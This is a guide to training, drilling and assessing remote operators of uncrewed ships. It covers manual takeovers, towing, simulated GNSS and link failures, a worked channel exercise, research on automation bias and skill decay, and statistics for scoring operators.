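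The time allowed for a takeover should not depend on help from the other vessel. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2024, a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed vessel that the US agency NOAA was using to collect water samples, damaging it beyond repair. The NTSB found that the uncrewed vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). A takeover procedure only helps if someone is watching the vessel closely enough to start it.

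In a similar accident in a wind farm off Felixstowe, England, on 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel X18 collided, and X18 sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the UK's marine accident investigators, says the investigation is complete but gives no causes, so the accident is not yet evidence about manual takeovers. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes what may be the same collision. It reports that the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and that its crew did not see the low-lying uncrewed vessel.

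### Boarding and towing a ship that does not respond

If the ship doesn't respond to any order from shore, somebody may have to go aboard. On a crewed ship, the crew can steer from the steering gear compartment, and SOLAS requires them to practise this at least every three months. An uncrewed ship may have the same local controls, but a boarding team has to reach them and know how they work.

The ship can endanger people who come to help. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* warns that a damaged uncrewed vessel may behave unpredictably, have moving parts or contain live electrical systems. In the Navy towing accident, the sudden acceleration capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Jeans reports that the captain was rescued.

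The operator should order zero thrust and block automatic restarts before anyone approaches the ship. The boarding team should also physically isolate the propulsion as soon as they safely can, and always before towing begins, because the link to shore may fail or the software may send a new command. IMO expects measures that prevent autonomous or remote starts while authorised people are working on machinery. It also expects someone to isolate the fire-extinguishing systems before anyone enters a compartment they protect, since some release gas that can suffocate people.

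The centre and the boarding team then have to agree who has control. Once the team is using the local controls, the shore station should show that control is on board, and nobody ashore should be able to take it back without the team's knowledge. Under the Code, the master should be on board if anyone else is, with no exception for a repair or salvage team. Before an emergency, the owner should ask the flag state how this rule applies.

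An owner can't assume that a rescue service will recover the ship. CHIRP cites an IMO decision that state-funded services do not have to recover uncrewed vessels. CHIRP also describes a vessel that capsized in busy water on its way home, after managers had extended the mission despite the marine team's worries about the weather.

The operator has longer to arrange a tow, but that time can still run out. A ship drifting at 1 knot towards a shoal 3 miles away will reach it in three hours. A tug 20 miles away takes two hours to arrive at 10 knots, which leaves one hour to call out its crew and connect the tow. If the operator spends that hour trying to restart the ship before calling, there will be no time left to connect the tow. It is better to request the tug immediately and cancel it if the restart works.

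Anchoring may give the operator more time. IMO expects an autonomous ship to be able to anchor remotely or automatically during fallback states and emergencies. Where people cannot rig the emergency towing gear quickly, the ship should be able to deploy it remotely or automatically. The anchor and towing gear may both need electrical power, so the trainer should find out what still works in a blackout. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) has a chapter on salvage and towage for owners writing their own plan.

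### Going back to automatic operation

Even if the alert has cleared, a qualified person should establish why the system failed, repair or isolate the faulty part, and allow time for a full restart before the system is given control again. If the cause is still unknown, the ship may be able to continue at a lower level of control with extra supervision, provided its operational envelope allows this.

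The operator should then check:

- position and heading against a source that does not share the suspected fault
- the operational envelope, including any lower speed limit for the equipment still working
- nearby vessels on radar or camera against the planner's list
- the route, the next waypoint and the direction of the next turn
- the fallback settings and link timers, which a restart may have returned to their defaults

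On Aratere, the display showed a set course of 73.8 degrees when the officers expected 33. They might have noticed the difference if they had asked "What will the ship do first?" before pressing the button. IMO expects the master to verify and approve a changed route before the system uses it.

Some controllers also need resetting because they add up past heading errors to correct for steady wind or current. Suppose a controller adds 0.01 degrees of rudder per second for each degree of error, and the operator steers 5 degrees off its old heading order for ten minutes without anyone updating the order. The controller builds up 0.01 × 5 × 600, or 30 degrees of rudder, which it may apply as soon as it regains control. A well-designed controller stops adding or resets itself during manual steering, and the trainer should test whether the ship's controller does this.

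The safest way to restore automatic control is one level at a time, on a steady heading with plenty of room. The operator first engages heading control and checks that the ship holds its heading. Switching to course control then adds GNSS as an input, so if the ship starts to swing, the operator knows to check GNSS first. After returning to route following, the operator should watch the ship through at least one turn before paying attention to other ships.

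The Code recommends that the ship's systems keep their data for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. The operator's notes should include when they noticed the problem, what they thought was wrong and why they took over. The log should include every change of mode and control station. On Manawanui, the investigators had to use the recorded movements of the two thrusters to work out when the autopilot was on.

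## Designing and running the failure exercises

Routine work rarely produces the conditions in which a takeover fails or a sensor misleads the operator, as Aratere's many uneventful crossings showed, so a trainer has to create those conditions. It makes sense to build up from simple drills, because a trainee who has never compared a radar coastline with a chart will learn little from a scenario that requires it.

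### From the classroom to a supervised watch

The UK pilot scheme is detailed enough to serve as a model. Under the MCA's rules, trainees first take a course of at least 40 hours and receive the operational certificate. They then stand watches in a working centre for at least 120 hours over at least 15 days, and finally take another 40-hour course for the management certificate. They have five years to complete the whole programme.

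In the classroom, trainees can trace one value through their own ship's autonomy stack. They might start at the GNSS antenna and draw every system that uses the position. Arora (2026), in *GNSS disruption at sea*, lists the chart display, AIS, radar overlays and autopilot among them. The instructor then asks which displays would still agree with each other if the position were wrong. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends explaining how the ship's systems make decisions and presenting predefined scenarios openly. That suits the classroom, but later exercises should be less predictable.

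Part-task drills come next, each practising one skill on one sensor. For the compass, the instructor could show 30 short recordings of a radar image laid over a chart. Trainees have a minute for each to decide whether the heading is wrong, the position is wrong or nothing is wrong, then see the answer immediately. The drill takes half an hour on an ordinary laptop and gives more practice at recognising a rotated coastline than a day of full scenarios.

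Full simulator scenarios add traffic, time pressure and the takeover itself. The MCA wants them to run in real time and become harder as the course goes on. Trainees first get a briefing and time to learn the equipment. The provider records each exercise, has it peer reviewed and holds a debrief. One instructor may teach up to eight trainees. Instructors need at least 400 hours of experience as a remote operator.

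That ratio limits how much individual practice fits into the course. If each trainee does one scenario alone, and it takes an hour with the briefing and debrief, eight trainees need eight hours, a fifth of the minimum course. Running several workstations at once saves time, but one instructor cannot reliably see when each of eight people first looks at the radar. Glasgow Maritime Academy's *USV Remote Operator ROC Training by The World Yacht* advertises a 40-hour operational course for at most eight candidates at £9,500 each. The MCA requires providers to state what percentage of a course is simulated or practical, so a buyer can ask for that figure and how much of it deals with failures.

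During the supervised watches, trainees work through the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Training Record Book* (2025), which fills some of the gaps in the competency tables. Trainees must switch to back-up steering and propulsion and manoeuvre the vessel (task 7.12), intervene when an automated function leaves its safe limits (1.04), and explain which automated functions respond to failures (10.04). They also take part in drills for failed sensors and navigational equipment (10.09) and for spoofing and jamming (11.07). A holder of the management certificate must sign each task separately, and the master countersigns each section.

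The order of training is a weakness because trainees already hold the operational certificate when they start the record book, and the scheme requires the book only for the management course. An operator could therefore stand a watch before doing any of these drills. The owner has to provide ship-specific training before the first watch, and should move tasks 7.12, 10.04 and 10.09 into it. The record book also doesn't specify whether a "failed" sensor should stop sending data or give wrong values, so the owner should drill both.

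### Drills with a crew, and on a real ship

If the ship has a crew, a useful joint drill gives the crew and the shore operator different information. For example, the operator sees a normal heading, while someone on the bridge could check it against the magnetic compass. The instructor tells the crew to answer questions truthfully but not to volunteer information, so the operator has to think to ask. A later drill can cut the voice link too.

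A trainer can run this exercise without a ship by having people play the crew from another room over a headset. MARIN describes a larger version in which 12 naval professionals used linked simulators to operate a future frigate and four uncrewed vessels while unexpected events occurred.

Practice on a real vessel gives operators experience with a real communication link and its delays. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports a sea trial in which five participants overrode an autonomous vessel from shore. They played a captain responsible for ten ferries and took control at a separate driving station if they needed to. The trial took place in a sheltered harbour basin, which is a sensible place for a first live takeover.

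An instructor should not feed a false position to a real ship's steering in traffic. It is safer to send the false data to a copy of the ship's software ashore while the ship itself keeps using good data. Everyone should also agree on a phrase that means "this is a real emergency".

### Where the fault enters the stack

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a failure or false data into a simulator or test system. The point where the fault enters determines which parts of the ship's software can react to it. The table shows the options for injecting a false position.

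| Where the instructor changes the position | What reacts | Use and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal, sent by cable into a real receiver | The receiver and everything after it | The most complete test, but it needs special equipment and shielding so that the signal does not mislead anyone else |
| Messages from the receiver | Validity checks, sensor fusion, steering and displays | Suits most exercises |
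| Fused position | Steering and displays | Skips the checks, so an alert that the ship would raise may not appear |
| Operator's chart only | Nothing on the ship | Suits drills on a faulty display, but not on a faulty GNSS receiver |

Changing only the ship's position on the operator's chart is easy, but it can teach the reverse of what happens at sea. If the instructor moves the ship's symbol 200 metres north on the screen, the simulated ship stays on its planned track, and the trainee learns to look for a symbol that has left the track. With a slow GNSS error, the track controller keeps the symbol on the track while steering the ship off it.

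Changing the receiver's messages takes more care. If the instructor changes the position but not the speed and course values, the software may detect the mismatch and raise an alert, so the operator would no longer be practising for a silent failure.

To simulate data link failures, the instructor should likewise delay, drop or block the actual messages, in one direction or both, instead of blanking the screen. These faults can freeze the video while the chart beside it keeps updating, which is harder to notice than a blank screen.

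### When the simulator reacts differently from the ship

A simulator can run the ship's own navigation software or an imitation written by the simulator's builder. The imitation is cheaper and may be good enough for learning the controls. Failure exercises, however, are meant to teach trainees how the ship's software reacts to a failure, and the builder of an imitation may have guessed that reaction.

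Suppose the simulated system compares GNSS with radar and raises an alert when they differ by 100 metres, but the ship's own system makes no such comparison. Trainees can do well in the simulator by waiting for the alert, and more practice will strengthen that habit. On the ship, no alert will come, and they could run aground while waiting for it. Similarly, a simulated system that hands over control at any rudder angle would have taught Aratere's crew that the ordinary button always works.

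The MCA's simulator guidance requires simulators to reproduce a degrading link and its effects on the ship and the centre, failures of ship and centre systems, and emergency stops. It does not require simulators to use the ship's own software, and it does not mention sensors that send wrong but believable values. A simulator could therefore comply with the guidance but be unable to run the exercise at the end of this section.

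To check a simulator, the owner can inject the same fault into the simulator and the ship's real software, then compare the times and wording of the alerts, the mode changes and the rudder orders. Small timing differences rarely matter, but a missing alert or a different mode matters. If the builder can't correct the difference, the trainer should drop the exercise that uses that fault. The owner needs to repeat the comparison after every software update, because an update can make an accurate simulator wrong.

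The link needs the same check. *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* combined bridge simulators with scale models on a lake and found that control from the simulator's instructor station gave a more reliable connection than control by laptop. A reliable connection helps beginners learn to steer, but operators who have trained only with reliable connections will be unprepared for video that arrives three seconds late.

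Realistic scenery matters less for most sensor faults. An operator can learn to recognise a shifted coastline from a plain radar image, as long as the image moves as it would on the ship.

### Experiments that changed the training

The best evidence that exposure to failures changes behaviour comes from process control. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half.

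The students then worked for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. By the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one miss had helped the first group much more than the classroom warning had.

The benefit did not extend to false diagnoses. When the aid later gave one, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. These results suggest that practice with missing alerts will not teach ship operators to question a wrong diagnosis, and that each kind of failure needs its own exercise. Training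 reduced the errors without eliminating them, which fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, that training cannot prevent automation bias.

For *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Steve Casner of NASA and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise, though the experiment did not test that remedy.

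In 2018, Dutch researchers tested varied, unpredictable failure practice with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten knew what would fail and practised the same failure repeatedly before moving on to another. For the other ten, the failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and they often knew only that something would go wrong. In the main test, at a different airport, one engine slowly lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

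Pilots in the varied group took longer to identify some failures during practice, so an instructor need not worry about slow early results. But varying the engine failures did not clearly help pilots identify a false sensor reading. The researchers tested both groups on a failure neither had practised, in which the airspeed reading drifted away from the true speed. The groups took 118 and 136 seconds on average to identify it, a difference that could be due to chance.

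The closest maritime equivalent is *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (Kurt, Farag and colleagues, 2026), in which 61 certificated seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait with a spoofed position. Participants briefed on cyberattacks completed more safe passages than those given a routine briefing. They also relied less on the main electronic display and checked other sources more. The study compared briefings rather than kinds of simulator practice, and the cyberattack briefing may have told participants what to look for. In the Newcastle video experiment, half of even the better group missed the compass fault. Together, the two studies suggest that good instruction helps but is not enough.

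These results carry over to remote operators only in part. The life-support task resembles work in a control centre, because people watch a mostly reliable system on a screen, but the participants were students. The pilots were professionals, but they were already flying the aircraft and could feel it move, and the failures they faced developed in seconds. The Istanbul experiment used a ship's bridge. In the life-support and Dutch experiments, the test came on the same day as the practice, so neither shows what an operator will remember after three months without a failure. Varying the exercises and including every type of failure seems safe to adopt, but an owner should not assume the same size of improvement in a safety case.

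### Choosing the mix of exercises

Trainees should practice handling each important fault in two versions, one that starts abruptly and one that develops gradually. The abrupt version tests whether they can act while startled. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots with stronger startle responses processed information more slowly during simulated events. A startled operator can remember a short first action, such as reading the mode aloud, more easily than a long checklist.

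Gradual faults can take longer to develop than a normal exercise lasts. TechSpot describes a 2024 demonstration in which a Norwegian team raised the strength of a false satellite signal over about 40 minutes, until a map showed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. An instructor with less time can have the trainee take over the watch with the displayed position already 100 metres wrong, which also tests whether the trainee checks it at the handover.

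Trainees should practice single faults before combined ones, so that they learn what each looks like alone. The first combinations can be faults that share a cause, such as jamming that removes GNSS and disturbs the satellite link, and combinations of unrelated faults can come later. Three faults at once will mostly test how people cope with confusion, which is worth doing once or twice.

Some runs should contain no fault. If every run has one, a trainee who distrusts everything and takes over early will do well in training, then take over needlessly at sea. In a set of 12 runs, a trainer might include four without a fault, five silent failures and three announced ones. None of these experiments tested which proportion works best, and no course can reproduce the real rate if a fault occurs once in hundreds of watches. The runs should also vary in length, or trainees will learn that something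 always happens after ten minutes.

The MCA requires a briefing with clear objectives, but the briefing can keep the fault a surprise by giving an objective such as "keep both ships safe and report anything you doubt" without naming the fault.

### A complete exercise

The uncrewed cargo ship heads due east at 8 knots along the middle of a straight channel, in slack water and clear weather. At minute 12 it should pass between a lighthouse 1 mile south of the planned line and a pier head 0.8 miles north of it. From there on, a shoal lies 400 metres south of the line. The trainee also supervises a second ship in open water.

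The cargo ship has two GNSS receivers, but a selector passes on data from only one. As in the earlier examples, the rejection limit is 30 metres, and the ship slows to 4 knots one minute after losing the link and enters its fallback state after three minutes. In that state, it holds position using GNSS by default, but the operator can change this to "continue slowly on the last ordered heading". The voyage plan shows poor mobile coverage behind a headland.

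From minute 6, the instructor shifts the position reported by receiver 1 north by 30 metres a minute and changes the reported speed and course to match. The drift is slow enough for the software to accept. The table assumes that the trainee takes over at minute 12, but the instructor makes the injections at the same times whatever the trainee does.

| Minute | Instructor | What the screen shows | Expected action | Common mistake |
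|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hands over the watch with no fault present | Both ships normal, heading 090 | Read the mode and fallback setting; measure two radar distances | Accepting the handover without a radar check |
| 6 | Starts the drift | The symbol stays on the line, the heading moves to 097, no alert | Ask why the ship needs a 7-degree correction at slack water | Assuming there is a current |
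| 8 | Sends a caution about the second ship's backup compass | A new message; the first ship looks normal but is 60 metres south of the line | Deal with it quickly and return | Staying with the second ship |
| 10 | Lets the drift continue | Radar coastline 120 metres north of the charted one: under 2 millimetres on a 6-mile range, about 7 on a 1.5-mile range | Reduce the range and compare | Leaving the radar on 6 miles |
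| 12 | Lets the drift continue | Lighthouse at 0.90 miles by radar instead of 1.00, pier head at 0.90 instead of 0.80 | Say that the ship is 180 metres too far south; take heading control and order 060 | Moving the route north while the ship still steers by the false position |
| 13 | Lets the drift continue | "Off track" alert as the symbol moves north of the line | Trust the radar distances; return to 090 after about 90 seconds on 060 | Steering back to the displayed line |
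| 14 | If the trainee selects receiver 2, lets the software reject it | "Position rejected" alert | Check receiver 2 against radar; stay in heading control | Returning to receiver 1 because it raises no alert |
| 15 | Cuts the link's capacity and adds a 3-second delay | Frozen video beside a live chart | Check the timestamps; give small heading orders; change the fallback setting | Leaving the ship set to hold a false position |
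| 17 | Cuts the link and its backup | No new data from the ship | Estimate its position from the last radar fix; call the traffic centre | Sending the same order again and again |
| 21 | Restores the link | If receiver 1 is still selected, the symbol is 450 metres north of the ship | Confirm the control station, mode and heading; fix the position by radar | Going straight back to route following |
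| 25 | Ends the exercise | Ship under heading control | State the ship's condition and what remains unknown | Reporting the fault as solved |

The alerts at minutes 13 and 14 are the hardest part. Both appear because the trainee has responded correctly, but they can look like signs of a mistake. The software still relies on receiver 1, so it flags the ship's return to the real line as an error and the good receiver as a bad one.

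A trainee who has not acted by minute 17 can no longer keep the ship off the shoal. The ship continues to follow the false position and reaches the shoal at about 19 minutes and 20 seconds, while the link is down, and the instructor should let this happen. If the trainee has taken over in time, the ship will be about a third of a mile past its last reported position when the link returns.

Trainers who adapt the exercise can compare the actions they expect from trainees with Intertanko's *Jamming and Spoofing of GNSS* (2025), which has separate sections for navigators on detecting interference and responding to it.

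In the debrief, the trainee describes what happened before seeing the ship's true track. Otherwise, people tend to remember having been suspicious earlier than they were. The instructor then replays the true and displayed tracks together and asks:

- When did you first doubt the position, and what had you seen?
- Which of your checks used receiver 1?
- Why did the "off track" alert sound when the ship was returning to its real line?
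- What would the ship have done if the link had failed at minute 11?
- What did you know about the coverage behind the headland before you took the watch?

On the fourth question, the ship would have slowed down, tried to hold a position that was moving, and drifted towards the shoal at 30 metres a minute.

Some training systems can also compare a trainee's decisions with a computer's, as *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) does for collision avoidance. That could help in ordinary traffic exercises. In this exercise, however, software that used the false position would mark the correct turn as a mistake, so the instructor has to judge the turn against the true track.

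In a later session, the instructor can run the same channel with a real 1-knot current setting north and no fault. The heading again settles at 097, but the radar coastline now matches the chart, so the right decision is not to intervene. If the trainee takes over anyway, they need more practice with the radar comparison before they try another full scenario.

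## Testing operators and keeping their knowledge current

A trainee may keep the ship afloat in the channel exercise by taking over whenever anything looks odd. The assessor needs to consider several measures together to tell good judgement from a habit that happened to work.

| Measure | How to score it | In the channel exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the fault to the first remark or action that shows doubt | Count from minute 6, when the drift starts |
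| Diagnosis | The trainee names the faulty input and the evidence | The GNSS position is wrong, because two radar distances contradict it |
| Fallback or takeover | Compare the choice with the best one for that ship and place | Take over, because the default fallback state would hold a false position |
| Control afterwards | Closest distance to danger, overshoot and large corrections, all from the true track | Return to the real line without swinging far past it |
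| Needless takeovers | Count them in runs without a fault | In the later run with a real current, leave the automation in control |

The report on a course should give the number of trainees who missed a fault next to the detection times, because an average time can mislead. If five of ten trainees notice a fault after three minutes and the other five never notice it, the average for those who noticed is three minutes, which sounds good even though half the group missed the fault.

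Under the UK's training rules, providers choose the measures and the number of failures. For each simulated assessment, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) requires a pass or fail criterion, a maximum time and instructors trained to apply them. Providers must tell candidates the criteria beforehand, but they can explain the five measures without revealing which faults will occur.

### When the trainee follows the wrong procedure correctly

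"Procedure followed" is a weak criterion for assessing how a trainee handles a silent failure, because there may be no procedure specific to that failure. Suppose a trainee in the channel senses that something is wrong and uses the MCA's generic checklist for loss of control systems. Its steps include informing the master, considering a safe state and plotting the vessel's last known position. The trainee completes them all, but the ship's position data is wrong, so the ship drifts towards the shoal while attempting to hold position, and the trainee gives the coastguard a position that is wrong by the same amount. The trainee would still pass an assessment based on whether the listed steps were completed.

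A second trainee measures two radar distances, takes heading control and steers back to the real line without opening a checklist. The same sheet has no space to record any of this.

A better criterion describes the result the operator must achieve and the evidence they must give. For this exercise, it might require the operator to say, without a prompt and within eight minutes of the start of the drift, that the displayed position is wrong, to give an independent measurement as the reason, and to keep the ship at least 100 metres from the shoal. Checklists are still useful for the steps after diagnosis.

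### Behavioural markers

Times and tracks do not show how the trainee reached a decision. To judge this, assessors in aviation, surgery and other safety-critical work use behavioural markers, which are short descriptions of good and bad behaviour that they can observe and tick off. Lynch developed a set for remote operators and the automated systems they work with.

In the first stage, Lynch reviewed existing marker systems for human teams, including ship's officers, pilots and fire commanders, and collected 79 markers. Lynch then checked whether each one made sense for a person working with a machine, kept 38 unchanged, reworded 14, dropped 27 and added nine. Most of the dropped markers were about leadership and communication between people, and six of the nine new ones are about trust. In the third stage, Lynch went through the list again from the machine's side. The resulting markers,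 such as whether the system warns promptly of a hazard, are more useful for judging a design than for judging a trainee.

Two specialists in training operators of autonomous ships reviewed the markers. Lynch then looked for them in video of two hour-long series of drone test flights. A little over a third of the markers for people appeared. Nothing went wrong on the flights, so none of the markers for stepping in when the automation reaches its limits appeared. The trial therefore shows that an observer can see some of these behaviours in a control room, but not whether operators who score well catch more failures.

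The markers are general, so an assessor has to decide what each would look like in a given exercise. The table shows this for five of them.

| Marker | Tick as shown | Tick as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses several sources of information | Measures radar distances to the lighthouse and pier head | Compares two displays that both use receiver 1 |
| Stays aware despite distractions | Deals with the second ship's caution and returns | Stays with the second ship |
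| Selects a suitable level of control | Takes heading control | Moves the route while the ship still steers by the false position |
| Knows when to depart from a standard procedure | Explains why the "off track" alert is misleading | Follows the off-track procedure back to the displayed line |
| Checks whether a decision has worked | Confirms by radar that the ship is back on its real line | Watches only the symbol on the chart |

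One of Lynch's markers could penalise an operator for acting correctly. It treats willingness to accept corrections from the automation as good behaviour and rejecting them as bad. In the channel, the automation's correction would put the ship back on the wrong line, so the assessor has to know the ship's true position before scoring the operator.

Lynch warns that observers can be biased and can give too much weight to the first and last things they see. Objective measures such as the five above help. The owner can also have two assessors score the same recording separately, but a high rate of agreement may be due to chance. If each assessor ticks "shown" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the items on average.

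Assessors can easily overlook actions that a trainee omits. In a task analysis, Lynch broke a survey mission by an uncrewed vessel into 421 operator steps and predicted 510 possible errors. The most common kind, about a third of the total, was leaving out an action. Although these errors were predicted rather than observed, they are a good reason to give assessors a list of expected actions before the exercise. Only 55 of the 421 steps were part of normal operation, so an assessor who observes an uneventful watch will see very little of what the operator needs to know.

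### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose an operator catches all ten failures that an instructor injects. If the operator's true miss rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of catching all *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an operator misses none of the ten failures in a test, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is 26%, because an operator who misses more than 26% of such failures would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

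| Failures injected | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

An operator would have to catch 299 silent failures in a row to support a safety case that assumes a miss rate of only 1%, and no owner will run that many tests on each operator. Even then, the result would apply only to failures like those tested and to operators who know they are being tested. Needless takeovers are just as hard to rule out, since an operator who leaves the ship alone in all four fault-free runs could still take over needlessly up to 53% of the time.

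A short test is also an imprecise way to certify one person. A pass mark of ten out of ten would fail 40% of the operators who miss only one failure in 20, and pass 11% of those who miss one in five. It is more sensible to require each candidate to handle every critical type of failure correctly, allow a retest with different faults after more practice, and make no claim about a miss rate. The owner can then estimate that rate by adding up results from refresher sessions. At five failures a quarter, an operator will have faced 30 by the sixth session, after about 15 months, though the total means less if the ship or the operator's skill has changed during that time.

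Judging a whole course is easier because many trainees' results can be pooled. If 30 trainees face one failure each and none misses it, the average miss rate is probably below 10%. Ten trainees facing three failures each provide less information, because one person's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.3, the 30 results provide about as much information as 30/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or 19, independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 15%.

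A course can have a good average result even if one operator performs dangerously badly. If one operator in ten misses every silent failure and the rest miss none, the course has a 10% miss rate, but the ships are unprotected against silent failures whenever that operator is on watch. The owner needs the course result to decide whether the training works and the individual results to decide who stands a watch.

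### How quickly skills fade

Test results also go out of date. Most of the evidence on how fast emergency skills fade comes from medicine, where staff also train for events they rarely face. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors performed worse six months after a course, regardless of experience. After four years the benefit had gone, and the researchers recommended retraining every two years.

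Refresher courses help, but perhaps not with every skill. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* followed nursing students in the Philippines who had learned to start a newborn breathing with a bag and mask within 60 seconds. They took an average of 56 seconds after the first training, 84 seconds two months later, and 70 seconds two months after a refresher. By then, however, their overall practical score had fallen further. Students who trained over video lost skill at about the same rate as those who trained in person, which is encouraging for owners with several control centres.

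These intervals are a weak guide to remote operation. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, found that few studies aimed to measure skill loss itself, and *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* cites some studies in which skills lasted 14 months. Inserting a tube is also very different from recognizing that a display may be wrong. But none of this evidence suggests that operators will keep their skills for years without practice.

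An owner can measure the decline by testing operators with an unannounced silent fault one, three and six months after training. If the limit for noticing a compass error is ten minutes, and operators average six minutes at first, eight after three months and eleven after six, the refresher should come at about three months. Until the owner has these figures, a short recognition drill every month and a full silent-failure scenario every quarter would be a cautious start. Spreading the practice out also gives the trainer more results for each person.

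### Certificates and renewal

Formal renewal is much less frequent. Under the UK scheme, operators are expected to update their training every five years. The MASS Code's training chapter sets no interval for refresher training.

DNV's recommended practice *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (DNV-RP-0323, 2021) is for organisations that certify remote operators. It covers training, time in a control centre, assessment, certification and re-certification, with a separate chapter on maintaining competence. Relevant experience from other industries may replace time in a control centre on a case-by-case basis. An owner who allows this should still test the person on failures that can occur on that ship, because someone experienced in supervision, such as a drone pilot, may know nothing about gyrocompasses.

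The 2021 edition of DNV's companion standard, *Competence of remote control centre operators*, is no longer active, so an auditor should ask which edition an operator was assessed against. DNV's *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons* gives a five-year validity period for the examining body's certificate, but does not set how long an operator's own certificate lasts.

Operators who work ashore also have to keep their seafarer's certificates valid. Officers certified under STCW normally revalidate every five years, often by showing a year of sea service in that time. Under the Code, the flag state may accept remote experience as equivalent to sea service, but IMO limits this to revalidation, so it does not count toward a first certificate.

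The provision is reasonable, because without it experienced operators would have to leave the centre to keep their qualifications. However, an operator could get full credit for a year of quiet watches without ever handling a failure. A flag state could ask for a record of failure drills as well as the hours.

### When a software update makes the training wrong

A software update can make part of an operator's knowledge wrong. Suppose the cargo ship used to switch to its second compass two seconds after losing the first. To avoid needless switching, the supplier changes the software so that it keeps using the last heading reading for 30 seconds before switching. An operator who has practised this failure many times will wait for the switch, and so might react later than someone with no training. If the wind is turning the ship at 20 degrees a minute, the ship will be 10 degrees off its heading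 by the time the software switches.

IMO calls for extra surveys of the ship and the centre after major modifications, which may include updates that affect the compatibility, security or stability of software. It also asks the owner to re-evaluate the concept of operations, which describes how the ship will run, after any software change. Neither provision mentions retraining, and a surveyor may not consider a new timer setting a major modification. The owner of Aratere treated its new steering controls as equivalent to the old ones, and it is easy to make the same mistake with software.

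A change procedure for the training department might be:

1. **Read the release notes for altered reactions.** Look for changes to timers, limits, alerts, modes and default settings. A note such as "improved heading stability" can hide a new reaction, so ask the supplier in writing what the ship will now do when each input is missing or wrong.
2. **Re-run the key fault tests before installation.** Include every failure for which the risk assessment relies on the operator, plus a few that the supplier says have not changed. Compare the alerts, modes and rudder orders with the old results.
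3. **Brief the operators before their next watch.** Describe the old reaction, the new one and what to do differently, then ask each operator to predict what the ship will do. Nobody returning from leave should take a watch without the briefing.
4. **Update the scenarios.** Correct the simulator, checklists, exam answers and recorded drills, and withdraw the old copies.
5. **Record the versions.** Note which software runs on each ship, in the centre and in the simulator, and which version each operator has trained on.

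The version record is most useful when a fleet updates in stages, because for a few weeks one operator may supervise two similar ships that react differently to the same failure. If the record is current, whoever plans the watch rota can avoid assigning both ships to the same operator. If one operator does supervise both, the display should show the difference.

An urgent security fix may have to be installed before the trainer has finished all the tests. The ship can then run with extra supervision or tighter limits until the tests are done. If the supplier later withdraws an update, the operators need another briefing, because the system will again react as it did before the update.

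The IMO wants remote operators to help validate the ship's systems in real conditions before certification. Owners can also have operators help test updates to those systems. An operator who has seen the new version fail in a test is a good person to write the briefing on the update.

### Feeding the logs back into the failure list

The ship's logs may contain failures that nobody thought to include in the tests. The Code's minimum storage period of 30 days is short for finding them, so the centre should save the data automatically after every takeover, fallback state and unexplained change of mode.

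The reviewer then compares each event with the trainer's failure list. Any failure missing from the list should be added. If the ship reacted differently from what the list describes, someone has to find out whether the list is wrong or the ship malfunctioned. The reviewer should also measure how long the operator took to notice the fault after it began, so that detection times in operation can be compared with simulator results.

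Silent failures leave no alarm in the log, so the owner has to search for them. The cargo ship raises an alert only if its compasses differ by more than five degrees. If the owner searches for smaller differences, they might find that the compasses were three degrees apart for 40 minutes one night and that nobody noticed. The trainer can turn the recording into an exercise, and the designers can reconsider the five-degree limit.

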